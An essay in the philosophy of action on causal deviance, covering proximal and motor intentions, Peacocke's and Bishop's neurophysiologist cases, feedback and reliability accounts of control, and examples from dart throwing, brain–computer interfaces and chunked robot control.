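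In an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti (1998), the two faster levels of intention conflicted. People pointed at a green target, which sometimes changed just as the finger set off. If it jumped, they were to point to its new place. If it changed colour, whether or not it also jumped, they were to stop. When the target did both within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, people's fingers swerved to the new place instead of stopping. Pacherie concludes that motor intentions are not entirely under the control of proximal ones. The swerve is a skilful correction of the sort that interested Frankfurt, but it went against what the person had agreed to do.

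Pacherie defines a minimal action as a bodily movement together with the motor intention that causes and guides it, and an intentional action as a minimal action together with the proximal intention that causes and guides that action. By these definitions, the finger's swerve is a minimal action but probably not an intentional one. The philosopher's shaking is not even a minimal action, because no motor intention caused it. His proximal intention made him nervous instead of acting on his motor system.

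This is a more informative diagnosis than "not in the right way", but more levels give a causal chain more places to go wrong. Pacherie notes that objects around us prime the movements that suit them even when we have no intention to act. Suppose the philosopher's alarm at his own plan makes him clutch at the glass, as someone losing his balance clutches at a rail, and he knocks it over. A motor intention guided the clutching, and his proximal intention caused it by way of the alarm, but he still did not knock the glass over intentionally. Pacherie's definition can exclude the case because it requires the proximal intention to guide the movement as well as cause it, so the account again depends on guidance.

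There is also some dispute about whether motor intentions count as intentions, since people are often unaware of them and could not put them into words. Pacherie replies that they represent goals and the means to those goals, that they succeed when the world comes to fit them, and that they cause what they represent. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of them still violate the constraints that intentions should meet, and identifies a narrower set that meets them. The choice of word makes little difference in the case of the philosopher and his glass. It matters more for machines, because a machine could very easily have intentions if a low-level control signal counted as one.

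### Do people need proximal intentions to act?

Pacherie thinks that people do many routine things without a proximal intention. A person may become aware of what she is doing partway through and decide to carry on, so that a proximal intention takes over an action it did not start. A proximal intention can also hold back a habit. Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, gives the example of an opera star who flies in for one performance of *Don Giovanni* in an unfamiliar staging and has to block some of the movements he learned in other productions.

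Other philosophers go further. Ann Bumpus argued in 2001 that intentions belong with planning. On this view, somebody who has looked forward to a television programme all week may form a proximal intention to turn on the set, but people do many spontaneous things intentionally without having an intention to do them. George Botterill doubted in 2010 that our everyday understanding of the mind has any clear place for proximal intentions. Marcela Herdova discusses well-known neuroscience experiments in which people flex a wrist whenever they like or press whichever of two buttons they like. Herdova argued in 2016 that whatever sets off these movements has too little in common with a standard proximal intention to count as one, and extended the argument in 2018 to spontaneous actions outside the laboratory.

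In *On snubbing proximal intentions* (2019), Mele replies that critics such as Bumpus and Herdova set an unusually high standard for having an intention, and that whether every intentional action involves a proximal intention is partly a question for neuroscience. He then ran two surveys with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Maria Khoudary to test whether ordinary speakers share the critics' view. If spontaneous actions need no intention, many people should agree that someone pressed a button intentionally but deny that he intended to.

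The people surveyed mostly did not separate acting intentionally from intending. In the first survey, 197 people in the United States read nine short stories, with results reported for eight, and rated statements about them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, Carlos presses whichever button he feels like pressing while scientists record his brain waves. The average rating was 6.27 for the statement that he intended to press the orange button and 6.28 for the statement that he pressed it intentionally. The matching statements about his brain wave, which he also produced but knew nothing about, averaged 2.08 and 2.18. Because people might have been thinking of an earlier intention, the second survey asked 231 people whether Carlos "had an intention to do that right then", and the average was 5.84. In most of the stories, only about one response in twenty, or fewer,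 separated acting intentionally from intending.

In another story, closer to Frankfurt's coasting driver, Greg drives over an empty plastic bag that he has noticed but doesn't care about. The average ratings were 4.2 for whether he intended to and 4.38 for whether he did it intentionally, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4, and answers varied widely. People seem to have been as unsure about things a person lets happen as philosophers are.

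Mele and colleagues acknowledge that their participants saw many similar questions in a row and may have noticed the pattern, and that the stories don't fully convey how spontaneous the laboratory movements are. A bigger limitation is that the surveys measure how people use words. "Intended" and "intentionally" are so similar that many people may treat them as interchangeable, regardless of Carlos's mental state. The results count against the claim that ordinary thought has no place for proximal intentions, but, as Mele and colleagues recognise, they can't show that Carlos has one.

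In *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, Herdova (2024) replies to Mele that not every intentional action needs a proximal intention to trigger it, because intentions have many functions besides triggering actions and other states can trigger at least some kinds of intentional action.

If this is right, Mele's condition is too strong as a definition of action, because people can act without meeting it. The condition may still help diagnose deviance, since the glass case depended on what happened after the movement had begun, while Herdova's argument is about how movements begin. A habit might start the woman's hand towards her cup, and an intention might then sustain and guide it. But this compromise doesn't cover a sudden shout at a passing skateboarder, another of the survey stories, because the shout may be over before any intention could guide it.

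### Finding a proximal intention

Suppose somebody claims that a program has a proximal intention to delete a file. The program displays a message that it is about to do so, and the file disappears. The message and the deletion are not enough, because the philosopher could also have announced truthfully that he was about to knock over the glass, and the glass would have fallen. An investigator has to find the state that the message is supposed to express and then find out what that state does.

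The state must represent the deletion as something to be done now. A prediction that the file will soon be gone is not an intention to delete it, and a plan to delete it next week is a distal intention. If the state is a proximal intention that initiates the deletion, then blocking the state beforehand should normally prevent the deletion. A second process might still delete the file, though, just as a habit might move the woman's hand.

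A state can sustain an action only if the action takes some time. If the software has to delete a thousand files, the investigator can remove the state after five hundred and see whether the work stops. If the work continues, the state started it but did not sustain it. Deleting one small file may be too quick for the question of sustaining to clearly apply. For a longer job, we can also ask whether one intention lasts throughout or a series of similar ones follow one another.

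An investigator can test for guidance by changing what the state represents and nothing else. If the state now represents a different file, the software should delete that one instead. An error that would delete the first file whatever the state represented would be the software's equivalent of the shaking hand. The investigator should also check whether information about progress affects what the software does, for example whether it tries again when a file is locked. Mele allows the monitors to be separate from the intention, so this information can arrive in a different part of the system, as long as it can change what the system does next.

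A proximal intention may also be present without initiating anything. Asarnow's *On Not Getting Out of Bed* describes hearing the alarm, forming the intention to get up now and still lying there for a while. If that description is right, the absence of a deletion does not show that the software had no intention to delete. Nor would the absence of a proximal intention show that a deletion was not an action, if Herdova is right that other states can trigger intentional actions. Finding that a system's internal states do the jobs Mele describes is therefore better evidence than finding that they don't.

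## The patient moved by a neurophysiologist: Bishop's feedback condition

In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can tell from the state of a patient's brain what she intends to do. When she intends to raise her arm, he decides to stimulate the nerves to her muscles in exactly the pattern needed to carry out her intention. Her intention therefore causes her arm to go up, but Peacocke denied that she raised it. He thought that agents must originate their own actions, and the neurophysiologist originated this movement.

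The patient's body does exactly what she intends, and does so because she intends it. The hand of Mele's philosopher, by contrast, would have shaken the same way whether he intended to knock over the glass or the water jug.

### A movement that follows the intention

John Bishop's *Natural Agency* (1989) contains the best-known response to Peacocke's case. In a passage that Keil quotes, Bishop's test for sensitivity is whether, "had the agent's intention differed in content, the resulting behavior would have differed correspondingly".

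The patient meets the condition that her movements would vary with her intentions. If she had intended to cross her legs, the neurophysiologist would have read that intention and stimulated the nerves to her legs. If she had intended to raise her arm only halfway, he would have raised it halfway. If he is good at his job, her movements may match her intentions more closely than a clumsy person's do.

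The related requirement that a mental state cause the movement in virtue of its content doesn't exclude the case either. Nerve impulses have no such content, but Schlosser's *Bending it Like Beckham* sets them aside because they belong to a lower level of explanation than our everyday talk of intentions and nervousness. In Peacocke's case, the neurophysiologist's intention that the patient's arm should go up comes between her intention and her movement at the everyday level. His intention has the right content, so at that level the content seems to be preserved all the way from her intention to her movement.

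Keil doubts that a causal theorist in Davidson's tradition can appeal to sensitivity. For Davidson, one event causes another however we describe them, whereas sensitivity depends on what the intention is an intention to do. This is a problem for anyone who wants to repair Davidson's theory using only its own resources. Bishop was willing to add to them, but Peacocke's case shows that adding sensitivity is not enough.

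### The assistant who holds the wires

Peacocke's own solution was that the causal chain "should not run through the intentions of another person". Bishop's counterexample is a patient whose nerves connect to her muscles only through wires, which an assistant holds in place. If he lets go, her arm stays down. He holds the wires intentionally, so the chain from her intention to her arm runs through his intention, yet it is hard to deny that she raises her arm. Aguilar's *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* adds that Peacocke's rule is arbitrary, since causal theorists let the chain run through nerves and wires and need a reason to exclude another person's action.

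Bishop called such chains "heteromesial", meaning that they pass through the intentional action of a second agent. Myles Brand thought every such chain deprives the first person of the action, but Bishop thought only some do. In Peacocke's case, he wrote, the movement is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist", even if the neurophysiologist makes it his policy to match the patient's intentions. The assistant, by contrast, controls only whether her nerves stay connected.

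Bishop insisted that a causal analysis of action must not mention actions or exercises of control, since these are what it has to explain. "Up to" is too close to "under the control of", so he needed to find a difference in the causal arrangement itself.

### A temporary servosystem

Bishop's condition concerns the way an intention sustains a movement, which he thought mattered more to control than sensitivity did. To show that sustaining is not a mysterious kind of causation, he compared it to the working of a servosystem, a closed-loop mechanism that keeps a quantity within a narrow range despite influences that tend to push it out. On his account, when someone forms an intention to make a simple movement, her motor system temporarily sets up a servosystem whose function is to produce that movement. Her intention sustains the movement by playing its proper part in this system.

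A small calculation shows how much feedback contributes. Suppose a hand should stay at a certain height, but something pushes it down by 1 unit at every step. Without feedback, the hand is 10 units too low after 10 steps. Now suppose the system measures the error before each new push and removes half of it. If the error is *e* after one step, it is *e*/2 + 1 after the next.

| Step | Error without feedback | Error with half corrected |
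|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.00 |

The error settles at 2 because each correction, which removes half the error, then moves the hand back by 1 and cancels a push. A system that removed only a quarter of the error would settle at 4. Stronger corrections help up to a point, but a system that moved the hand by three times the measured error would overshoot further each time, with errors of 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on.

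The patient's intention sets the target height. If she decides to hold her hand higher, the system pulls it towards the new height, as sensitivity requires. If she gives up the intention, the system no longer has a target and the pushes move her hand, so the intention was sustaining the hand's position.

The arithmetic and the path of the patient's hand would be the same whether her brain or the neurophysiologist's did the halving.

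### Where the feedback goes

Bishop thought the two cases differ in where feedback about the patient's arm goes. Suppose that Peacocke's patient intends to hold out her arm and it begins to sag. The neurophysiologist notices and stimulates the nerves more strongly. A servosystem is keeping her arm where she intends, but the feedback goes to him. When the assistant holds the wires, the feedback goes to the patient's own brain, which adjusts its outgoing signals. Aguilar quotes Bishop's conclusion that "the agent's own central mental processes" must register the feedback and respond to it.

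Bishop then gave a full definition of a basic intentional action, which is one that a person does without doing it by means of some other action. He presented it as the "Final Breakthrough" in the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. Slightly rearranged, it says that someone performs such an action if and only if:

1. She has a basic intention to do it.
2. Her having this intention causes her to produce behaviour of the kind that the action involves.
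3. The causal mechanism from the intention to the behaviour satisfies the sensitivity condition.
4. If this mechanism involves feedback, the signal goes back to her central mental processes "if to anyone's".

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes feedback as a necessary condition on Bishop's view, but the wording of the definition is weaker than that. It contains two ifs, and between them they allow several arrangements:

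| Where the feedback goes | Is the feedback clause satisfied? |
|---|---|
| There is no feedback | Yes |
| To a reflex or a device, but to nobody's central processes | Yes |
| To the agent | Yes |
| To the agent and another person | Yes, as worded |
| Only to another person | No |

The definition therefore excludes feedback that goes to the wrong person, but it does not require any feedback. This allows for movements that are too quick to correct, such as the throw of a dart, but it also allows for a version of Peacocke's case. Suppose that the neurophysiologist reads the patient's intention to flick a finger, sends a single burst down the nerve and looks away. The mechanism has no feedback, so the feedback clause is satisfied, and the flick matches her intention and would have varied with it. By Bishop's definition, she seems to have flicked her finger, although the flick was as much up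 to the neurophysiologist as a longer movement would have been.

Bishop could say that the patient did not "produce" the flick. But then "produce" would distinguish the cases, which he meant feedback to do. He could also drop the first "if" and require feedback for every action, but he would have to say that movements too quick for feedback are never actions.

### Passing the feedback on

Aguilar raises another problem that arises even with plenty of feedback. Suppose the neurophysiologist learns that the patient's arm is sagging and passes the information on to her brain. If a person can serve as a bridge from her brain to her arm, as the assistant does, it is hard to see why a person couldn't also be a bridge in the other direction. The feedback now reaches both the patient and the neurophysiologist, so the definition no longer excludes the case, even though the neurophysiologist is still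 moving her body. Aguilar thinks Bishop cannot easily object, because Bishop treats agents as systems, and the two people now make up one larger system.

Bishop has a partial answer. He wrote that the agent's central processes must respond to the feedback as well as register it, and Aguilar's story leaves open whether the patient's do. Perhaps the neurophysiologist corrects the sagging himself and only keeps her informed. In that case, her arm would move exactly as before if she stopped receiving the feedback, so she isn't helping to control it.

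Alternatively, he makes no corrections of his own. When she feels her arm sag, she intends to lift it a little, and he reads this new intention and stimulates the nerves accordingly. If somebody cut off her information about her arm, it would drop. The neurophysiologist is now much more like the assistant with the wires, and it is no longer obvious that she isn't acting. Any remaining doubt is because he could make her arm do something else entirely, whereas the assistant can only let go.

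### Mirrors and fake images

Feedback might also come from outside the body, and Aguilar imagines a patient who gets hers from mirrors and fake images. She uses what she sees to try to control her movements, and her body happens to move as she intends. Her intention causes the movement, the mechanism is sensitive to what she intends and she gets feedback, but she is moving blindly and succeeds by accident. Such illusions can be very convincing. In an experiment that T. I. Nielsen published in 1963, people watched somebody else's hand moving in exact agreement with their own and strongly believed that it was theirs.

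Suppose the servosystem's measuring instrument jams and shows an error of zero at every step. The system still receives feedback, but the feedback is false, so it never corrects the hand. After 10 steps the hand is 10 units off, just as it would be without feedback. If nothing had been pushing the hand down, it would have stayed on target, but only by luck.

Aguilar points out that Bishop's definition does not require feedback to be information about how the movement is really going, so it does not exclude a jammed reading. Engineers use the word with that requirement, and Bishop may well have taken it for granted. But Aguilar argues that adding it to the definition would raise familiar problems about deviance in the theory of knowledge. For example, a damaged sensory nerve might distort a signal from the arm, and damage further along might happen to undo the distortion. The movement would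 have caused the signal, but the signal would be accurate only by luck. To exclude such cases, Bishop would have to say that the movement must cause the signal in the right way.

### What the central processes are

Aguilar also objects that Bishop never explains what the central mental processes are. Something has to receive the feedback, process it and send out a correction, and an intention could hardly do all this by itself. If the temporary servosystem does it, we have to ask which part, and then the same question arises about that part. If the central processes do it, we need to know how they work and whether people are conscious of them. Without an answer, Aguilar thinks, the central processes come to resemble an agent who causes things in a way that nobody can analyse further. This is ironic, because Bishop set out to explain agency without appealing to such an agent.

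The regress seems less worrying than the vagueness. In the numerical example, the part that receives the information only has to halve a number, so it doesn't need a smaller part inside it that understands the reading. But a thermostat could halve a number too, so this doesn't explain why a correction belongs to the patient when one part of her nervous system makes it and not when another does. Frankfurt faced the same question about the widening of the pupils. Buehler's proposal that guidance is the individual's own when the brain's executive system controls it would be one way to answer it, at least for primates.

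It is also unclear which intention is operating as the feedback comes in. Aguilar asks whether the intention that starts a movement is the same one that carries it through. If it is, Bishop must explain how it persists throughout the movement. If several intentions follow one another, he must explain how they work together and respond to the feedback. According to Aguilar, Bishop partially addressed this in 1997 and has acknowledged in personal communications that the work is unfinished.

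### The helper who adjusts his grip

In the review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, the philosopher Ruben praises the theory as the best attempt of its kind but argues that the feedback clause also excludes genuine actions. In Ruben's version of the assistant's case, an artificial nerve has snapped and a friendly neurophysiologist holds the ends together until somebody can solder them. Now suppose that he has to watch the patient and keep adjusting his hold as she moves. The feedback goes to him, as it did in Peacocke's case, but it would be strange if his extra care meant that she was no longer acting. Nobody would say that a device making the same adjustments automatically had stopped her from acting, and the neurophysiologist is doing the same job by hand.

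Bishop can accept this if the feedback also reaches the patient. But if her arm is numb and she isn't looking at it, the feedback reaches only the helper, and by Bishop's definition the patient isn't moving her arm.

We could try to save the theory by asking what the feedback is used for. The helper uses it to keep the nerve working, whatever movement the patient intends, while Peacocke's neurophysiologist uses it to correct the movement itself. This seems to be the difference that matters, but Bishop's definition covers only where the feedback goes.

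### Steering somebody's decision

*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) extends the idea of a chain through a second agent to cover decisions. Its example comes from Derk Pereboom's argument that nobody is morally responsible if earlier causes determine everything people do. A team of neuroscientists can alter the brain of a man called Plum by remote control. Just before he starts to consider whether to kill Ms White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill her. Pereboom thinks Plum acts but is not morally responsible, and argues that Plum does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary murderer whose decision has natural causes.

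Buckareff answers that Plum's decision is not even an action. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the causal chain from this intention to his decision passes through the neuroscientists, who intend him to decide on murder and have the power to ensure it. Natural causes have no intentions about what an ordinary murderer decides, so his decision is still an action.

For Buckareff, Plum's agency depends on who guides the process and for whose purposes. If Plum had brain damage, an implant that took over from the damaged tissue and enabled him to make decisions would become part of him, since it would have no purposes of its own. Neuroscientists who pledged to help him do whatever he wanted would be like the implant, although they would share responsibility with him. But removing the neuroscientists would not necessarily restore Plum's agency. They could leave behind a device that carried out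 his intentions only when they matched the neuroscientists' own, and Buckareff would count the device as acting on their behalf.

Plum's case isn't as close to Peacocke's as Buckareff suggests. The patient's movement varies with what she intends, whereas Plum intends only to reach a decision and the neuroscientists fix which one. It is also unclear that they guide his reasoning as it happens, since in Pereboom's version they press the button before he begins. Pereboom compares this to hearing that your football team has lost, which may make you more selfish for a while but doesn't stop you from acting. Buckareff replies that nobody uses the result to guarantee a particular decision. That is a real difference, but it concerns where the influence came from. Buckareff also claims that any feedback ultimately returns to the neuroscientists, but they need no feedback to press a button once. Plum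 could be monitoring his own reasoning, in which case Bishop's feedback clause would not exclude his decision.

### Brain–computer interfaces

Engineers have built machines that do part of what Peacocke's neurophysiologist does. A brain–computer interface records brain activity and translates it into commands for a computer, a robot arm or sometimes the person's own body. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, mentions a woman with tetraplegia who controlled a robot arm through 96 microelectrodes in her motor cortex. She reported that she could control it "automatically", without separate mental commands.

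Few people would deny that she was moving the robot arm. If she was, a causal chain can run through something that reads a person's intention and produces the matching movement, and still not be deviant. Peacocke's case must be different because the neurophysiologist decides what to do with the intention he reads.

Yashin's own cases involve interfaces that malfunction. The user looks at an icon on a screen, and the interface can either select it or delete it, depending on her brain activity. In each case she intends to select the icon and the interface selects it:

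1. The interface would have missed her command, but she accidentally blinks. The blink distorts the recording of her brain activity in such a way that the interface gets the command right.
2. She doesn't blink. An error in the interface's software would have made it miss her command, but another error cancels it out.
3. The interface is nearly perfect, but its designer has attached a module that sometimes swaps one command for the other. The module should have swapped this command, but it malfunctions and the command goes through.

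The user can't tell these cases apart. Yashin argues that she selects the icon when the module fails, because she is using an interface that works. When her command succeeds only because of the blink or the cancelling error, Yashin regards the causal chain as deviant.

Yashin thinks that requirements like Bishop's don't suit such interfaces. With so few commands available, a small change in the user's intention doesn't change the result. The interface also reads only a short stretch of brain activity, so her intention can't guide the operation as it unfolds. Feedback doesn't distinguish the three cases either, because she sees the icon respond in all of them.

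Sensitivity may be more useful than Yashin allows, because we can still ask what would have happened if the user had blinked while intending to delete the icon. If the interface would have selected the icon anyway, the result was not sensitive to her intention, which explains why the case is deviant. If the blink would have helped the interface recognise either command, the blink looks more like a lucky improvement in the recording, and it is less clear that she lacked control.

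Yashin prefers to treat the user and the interface as one system and ask whether the result came about through mechanisms that reliably connect intentions to outcomes. In the paper's review record, an anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft objected that reliability isn't the issue. Even if horror at the thought of dropping his partner always made Davidson's climber lose his grip, he would not be letting go intentionally. So the mechanism must be of the right sort as well as reliable, and we still need an account of which sort that is.

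The approach also depends on where the system's boundary lies. Yashin counts the cancelling errors as malfunctions inside the interface and the module as interference from outside, but if the manufacturer sold the interface with the module built in, it would be hard to say whether the module was inside or outside it. Yashin leaves the search for a criterion to future work. The question seldom arises for ordinary movements, because the system is the human body. But when an agent acts through equipment, as a language model does when other software executes its tool calls, we have to decide which parts belong to the agent before we can say whether the feedback returns to it.

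## Dart throws, numb limbs and robot arms: movement without feedback

A darts player aims at the bull's-eye and throws. She has obviously acted on purpose, but from some point in the throw onwards nothing she sees or feels can change where the dart lands, which makes the throw a ballistic action. Bishop's definition allows for such actions because it doesn't require feedback. Aguilar exempts them from the rule that agents monitor what they do, and describes the agent as essentially passive once she has triggered one. But if a rule about the nature of action has exceptions, the rule may be wrong. How serious this problem is depends partly on how much of a movement can run without feedback.

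### The last milliseconds of a throw

When someone throws a dart, the arm swings, the fingers open to release the dart, and the dart flies. The thrower cannot affect the flight, so it is a consequence of the throw, like the path of a gunman's bullet. Whether feedback can affect the release depends on how precisely it must be timed and how fast the nervous system responds.

In *Two Types of Motor Strategy for Accurate Dart Throwing*, Nasu, Matsuo and Kadota (2014) cite a calculation that a good player must time the release to within 1.8 milliseconds to hit a bull's-eye 4.4 centimetres across. They filmed eight competitive players and eight novices, each throwing 60 darts at a board 2.44 metres away. For each throw, they calculated where the dart would have landed if the player had let go slightly earlier or later. Four of the competitive players missed the best moment by less than 1.2 milliseconds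 on average.

The other experts had larger timing errors, in some cases no smaller than the novices'. They made up for this by moving the hand along a path on which the exact moment of release mattered less. One of them had a window averaging 12.4 milliseconds in which any release would have put the dart at the right height.

These figures may be too small. *Exploiting the geometry of the solution space* criticises Nasu and colleagues for assuming that the dart moves at the same speed as the finger, since it has to move faster to leave the finger. In that paper's own throwing tasks, people's timing errors stopped shrinking at between 14 and 25 milliseconds.

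Even 25 milliseconds is too short for a useful correction. Physiologists usually estimate that arm muscles begin to react to an unexpected push after roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds, but this first reflex takes little account of what the person is trying to do. Reactions that do take account of it need about 50 to 100 milliseconds, and deliberate ones need longer. If the player felt her fingers opening too late, the dart would be gone before her muscles could respond. Nasu and colleagues also regard the movement as too fast for corrections based on the sense of limb position. She may still be able to hold on to the dart at the start of the swing, but the release itself is open-loop.

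### Moving a limb without feeling it

Some people can make movements much slower than a dart throw without feedback from the limb. In 1917 the psychologist Karl Lashley described a man who had lost all sense of movement in one knee after a gunshot wound to the spinal cord. He could still control how far and how fast he moved the knee about as accurately as other people can.

In *Manual Motor Performance in a Deafferented Man* (1982), John Rothwell and colleagues studied G.O., a man with severe sensory nerve damage but almost normal muscle strength. With his eyes closed, he could move his fingers individually and trace figures in the air. He could move his thumb accurately through three different distances at three different speeds, and press with three different levels of force.

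Yet his hands were of little use to him in daily life. He couldn't write with a pen, fasten his shirt buttons or hold a cup in one hand. Unless he was watching, he couldn't keep a muscle contraction steady for more than a second or two or keep up long sequences of simple movements. Another patient, Ian Waterman, lost touch and the sense of position below the neck at 19. He taught himself to walk again by using sight in place of the lost feedback, and he falls if the lights go out.

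G.O. moved his thumb as far and as fast as the researchers asked, and he did so because he intended to. He could neither see nor feel the thumb, so some actions seem to need no feedback about the movement while it is happening.

The patients' abilities also separate Frankfurt's condition on action from Mele's, although people normally meet both. If somebody had quietly blocked G.O.'s thumb, he wouldn't have known, so he couldn't have made the correction that Frankfurt's idea of guidance requires. But he could presumably have stopped a slow movement halfway if he had changed his mind, because stopping takes only a new command from the brain. His intention could therefore sustain the movement, as Mele requires.

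All these men had learned to move while their senses worked normally, so their cases don't show that anyone could acquire such control without feedback.

### Predicting instead of sensing

One explanation for G.O.'s accuracy is that the brain predicts the results of its own commands. Neuroscientists call the mechanism that does this a forward model. In outline, it works like this:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it.
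2. The forward model combines the copy with the limb's last known position and predicts where the limb will go and what the movement will feel like.
3. If the prediction doesn't match the goal, the brain can adjust its next command before any sensation arrives.
4. When the sensation does arrive, any difference from the prediction reveals an error, which the brain can use to correct both the movement and the model.

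When G.O. moved his thumb with his eyes closed, only the last step was missing. His trouble with steady contractions is what we would expect if small errors build up when he cannot feel them.

Whether a prediction counts as feedback is easier to decide with the earlier example of a hand that something pushes down by 1 unit at every step. A system that measured the error and removed half of it each time kept the hand within 2 units of its target. Now suppose that the system removes half of the error it *predicts*, and that its forward model has learned to expect a push of 1 unit. After ten steps, the hand is this far below its target:

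| Actual push at each step | System corrects the measured error | System corrects the predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, as the model expects | 2 units | 2 units |
| 2 units | 4 units | 12 units |

The two systems do equally well while the push is as expected. When the push doubles, the measuring system settles at a new error of 4 units. The predicting system keeps correcting for the original push, so the hand sinks by about one more unit at every step.

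The prediction is therefore information about the command, not feedback about the movement, because it would be the same whatever the hand was doing. It may still be enough to catch a badly chosen command before the limb has gone far wrong. It also draws on past feedback, since the forward model is learned from earlier movements. So a player with a good forward model may notice during her swing that the throw is going to be poor. But if the dart slips in her fingers, the prediction won't reflect the slip until she feels it.

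### Control as repeatable success

If a person can control a movement without feedback, we need to define control another way. Shepherd starts from the thought that when someone's success looks lucky, we want to know whether she could do it again. His example is Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit a home run and his intention helped cause it, but he would almost certainly have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher.

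On this account, a person's control in carrying out a plan is her rate of success across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances in which she has the plan and tries to carry it out. Suppose Bill throws at the bull's-eye in 100 such circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. Each figure measures his control at a different level of precision. The measure also depends on which circumstances are included. An amateur may throw well with his own darts in his own pub and badly anywhere else, while a professional throws well almost everywhere.

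Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, uses this idea to define non-deviant causation. Slightly simplified, somebody's behaviour in carrying out a plan is non-deviantly caused if and only if:

1. It matches the plan about as closely as her behaviour normally does in circumstances of this kind.
2. It comes about by a causal route that leads to that degree of match often enough in such circumstances.
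3. The plan is one of its causes.

Mele's philosopher, whose hand shook and knocked over the glass, normally fails the second condition, because the same shaking would usually have missed the glass if it had been a little further away.

Bishop tests for sensitivity by considering what would have happened if the agent had intended something else, whereas Shepherd keeps the plan fixed and varies the circumstances. The philosopher Scott Sehon gives an example that shows why this difference can matter. A baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds, although his arm would have moved at the same speed if he had aimed for 69 or 71. Moving it that fast is still an intentional action. Shepherd can accept that it is, because the pitcher would reach about the same speed again.

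The account depends heavily on which circumstances we consider. Shepherd imagines that Tormund is anxious, which usually makes him perform badly, but also well rested, which usually makes him perform well. Whether a success is normal for him seems to depend on which fact we hold fixed. Shepherd's answer is to start from Tormund's actual situation and include everything that makes a causal difference, which here means both facts. That is reasonable, but it may be hard to do in practice.

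A more serious worry, which Yashin's reviewer also raised, is that deviant routes can be reliable. If the glass is so close to the edge of the table that any tremor will tip it off, the philosopher's shaking will knock it over nearly every time. Shepherd considers an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce only random movements. Any movement will make it fall, so whenever it intends to fall, it does. Shepherd accepts that the angel's fall is non-deviantly caused, provided it planned only to fall, not to fall in a particular way. By the same reasoning, the philosopher's shaking would be non-deviant if he intended only to knock the glass over somehow. Many people will think that he had no more control over his hand than before, and that only the position of the glass had changed.

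Reliability also doesn't settle who is in control of a movement. Peacocke's neurophysiologist, if competent, gives his patient a high rate of success at moving her arm as she intends. By the definition above, her movements seem non-deviantly caused. Shepherd treats what is "up to" an agent as a further question, and Peacocke's case suggests that it must be.

### What the two accounts say about the throw

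By Frankfurt's standard, the release alone is not under the player's guidance. She may be ready to correct the movement when her fingers open, but she isn't able to, because no correction could arrive in time.

Frankfurt's defenders could look for guidance over a longer stretch of behaviour. The player can stop before she starts her swing, and if this dart lands low she can aim a little higher with the next. But being able to refrain from a throw is different from being able to correct it, and adjusting the next dart doesn't correct the one already thrown. Frankfurt's defenders could also follow Aguilar and make an exception for ballistic actions, but they would still have to explain why the release is an action and a sneeze is not.

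Shepherd's account needs no exception for dart throws. Among the throwers Nasu and colleagues filmed, the best expert put 79% of their darts at the right height, and every expert did better than the best novice. Some throwers chose a forgiving path for the hand, which gave them a longer window for a good release. Of the 100 expert throws with the longest windows, 76 succeeded, compared with 44 of the 100 with the shortest. Nasu and colleagues suggest that these players could plan the path in advance. If so, they would be allowing for their own errors beforehand, which is a kind of flexibility that doesn't depend on correcting anything.

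The account also gives sensible results for a novice who hits the bull's-eye. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds only 4% of the time, by the same causal route that leads to her failures. Her successes and failures are both non-deviantly caused, and the difference between them is partly luck. So the novice did throw the dart at the board, although she had little control over hitting the bull's-eye.

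We need both accounts. Success rates measure how reliable a player's throws are, but not whether she could still correct one that was going wrong. Two people might hit a target equally often, one by planning well and the other by correcting as they went, but if somebody moved the target partway through an attempt, only the second could adjust.

### Robots that act in chunks

Many robots now move for much longer than a dart throw takes without using new information. They run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the red cube in the bowl", and output motor commands. The model usually produces a chunk, a sequence of future commands, rather than one command at a time. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the model uses new images to produce another.

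*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports tests on robots controlled by a model that outputs commands in chunks of 50. Each command covers 20 milliseconds, so a chunk covers one second. In the standard arrangement, the robot executes 25 commands and then pauses while the model computes the next chunk. During the half second it takes to execute those commands, nothing the cameras record affects which commands the arm receives.

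*DREAM-Chunk* (2026) gives a formula for the risk this creates. Suppose that at each step there is a probability *p* that something happens to make the rest of the chunk unsuitable, meaning that the model would now choose differently if it had a new image. The probability that this happens at least once in *H* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*H*. If *p* is 1%, the probability is about 5% for 5 steps, 22% for 25 steps and 39% for 50 steps. The formula assumes the same risk at every step, but a real robot faces more risk when it is about to grasp something than when it is moving through empty space.

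Robots that act on old images can miss moving objects. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot pick a red cube from a conveyor belt moving at up to 5 centimetres a second. A robot that executes 20 commands a second and uses a new image only after every 10 acts on old information for half a second, during which a cube on the fastest belt moves 2.5 centimetres. Robots that also paused to compute each new chunk of commands succeeded in only 20% of trials at this setting, while methods that computed the next chunk as the arm moved reached 60 to 75%.

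On the fastest belt, raising the rate from 20 to 30 commands a second let the robot finish each chunk sooner. This increased one method's success rate from 13% to 93% and another's from 0% to 33%. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the first difference is too large to be chance.

Delay reduces performance even when nothing else in the scene is moving. Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 milliseconds to their model's response time, and robots that paused between chunks got less done as the delay grew. Their own method starts computing the next chunk early, without changing the commands the robot will execute in the meantime, and it showed no loss at either delay.

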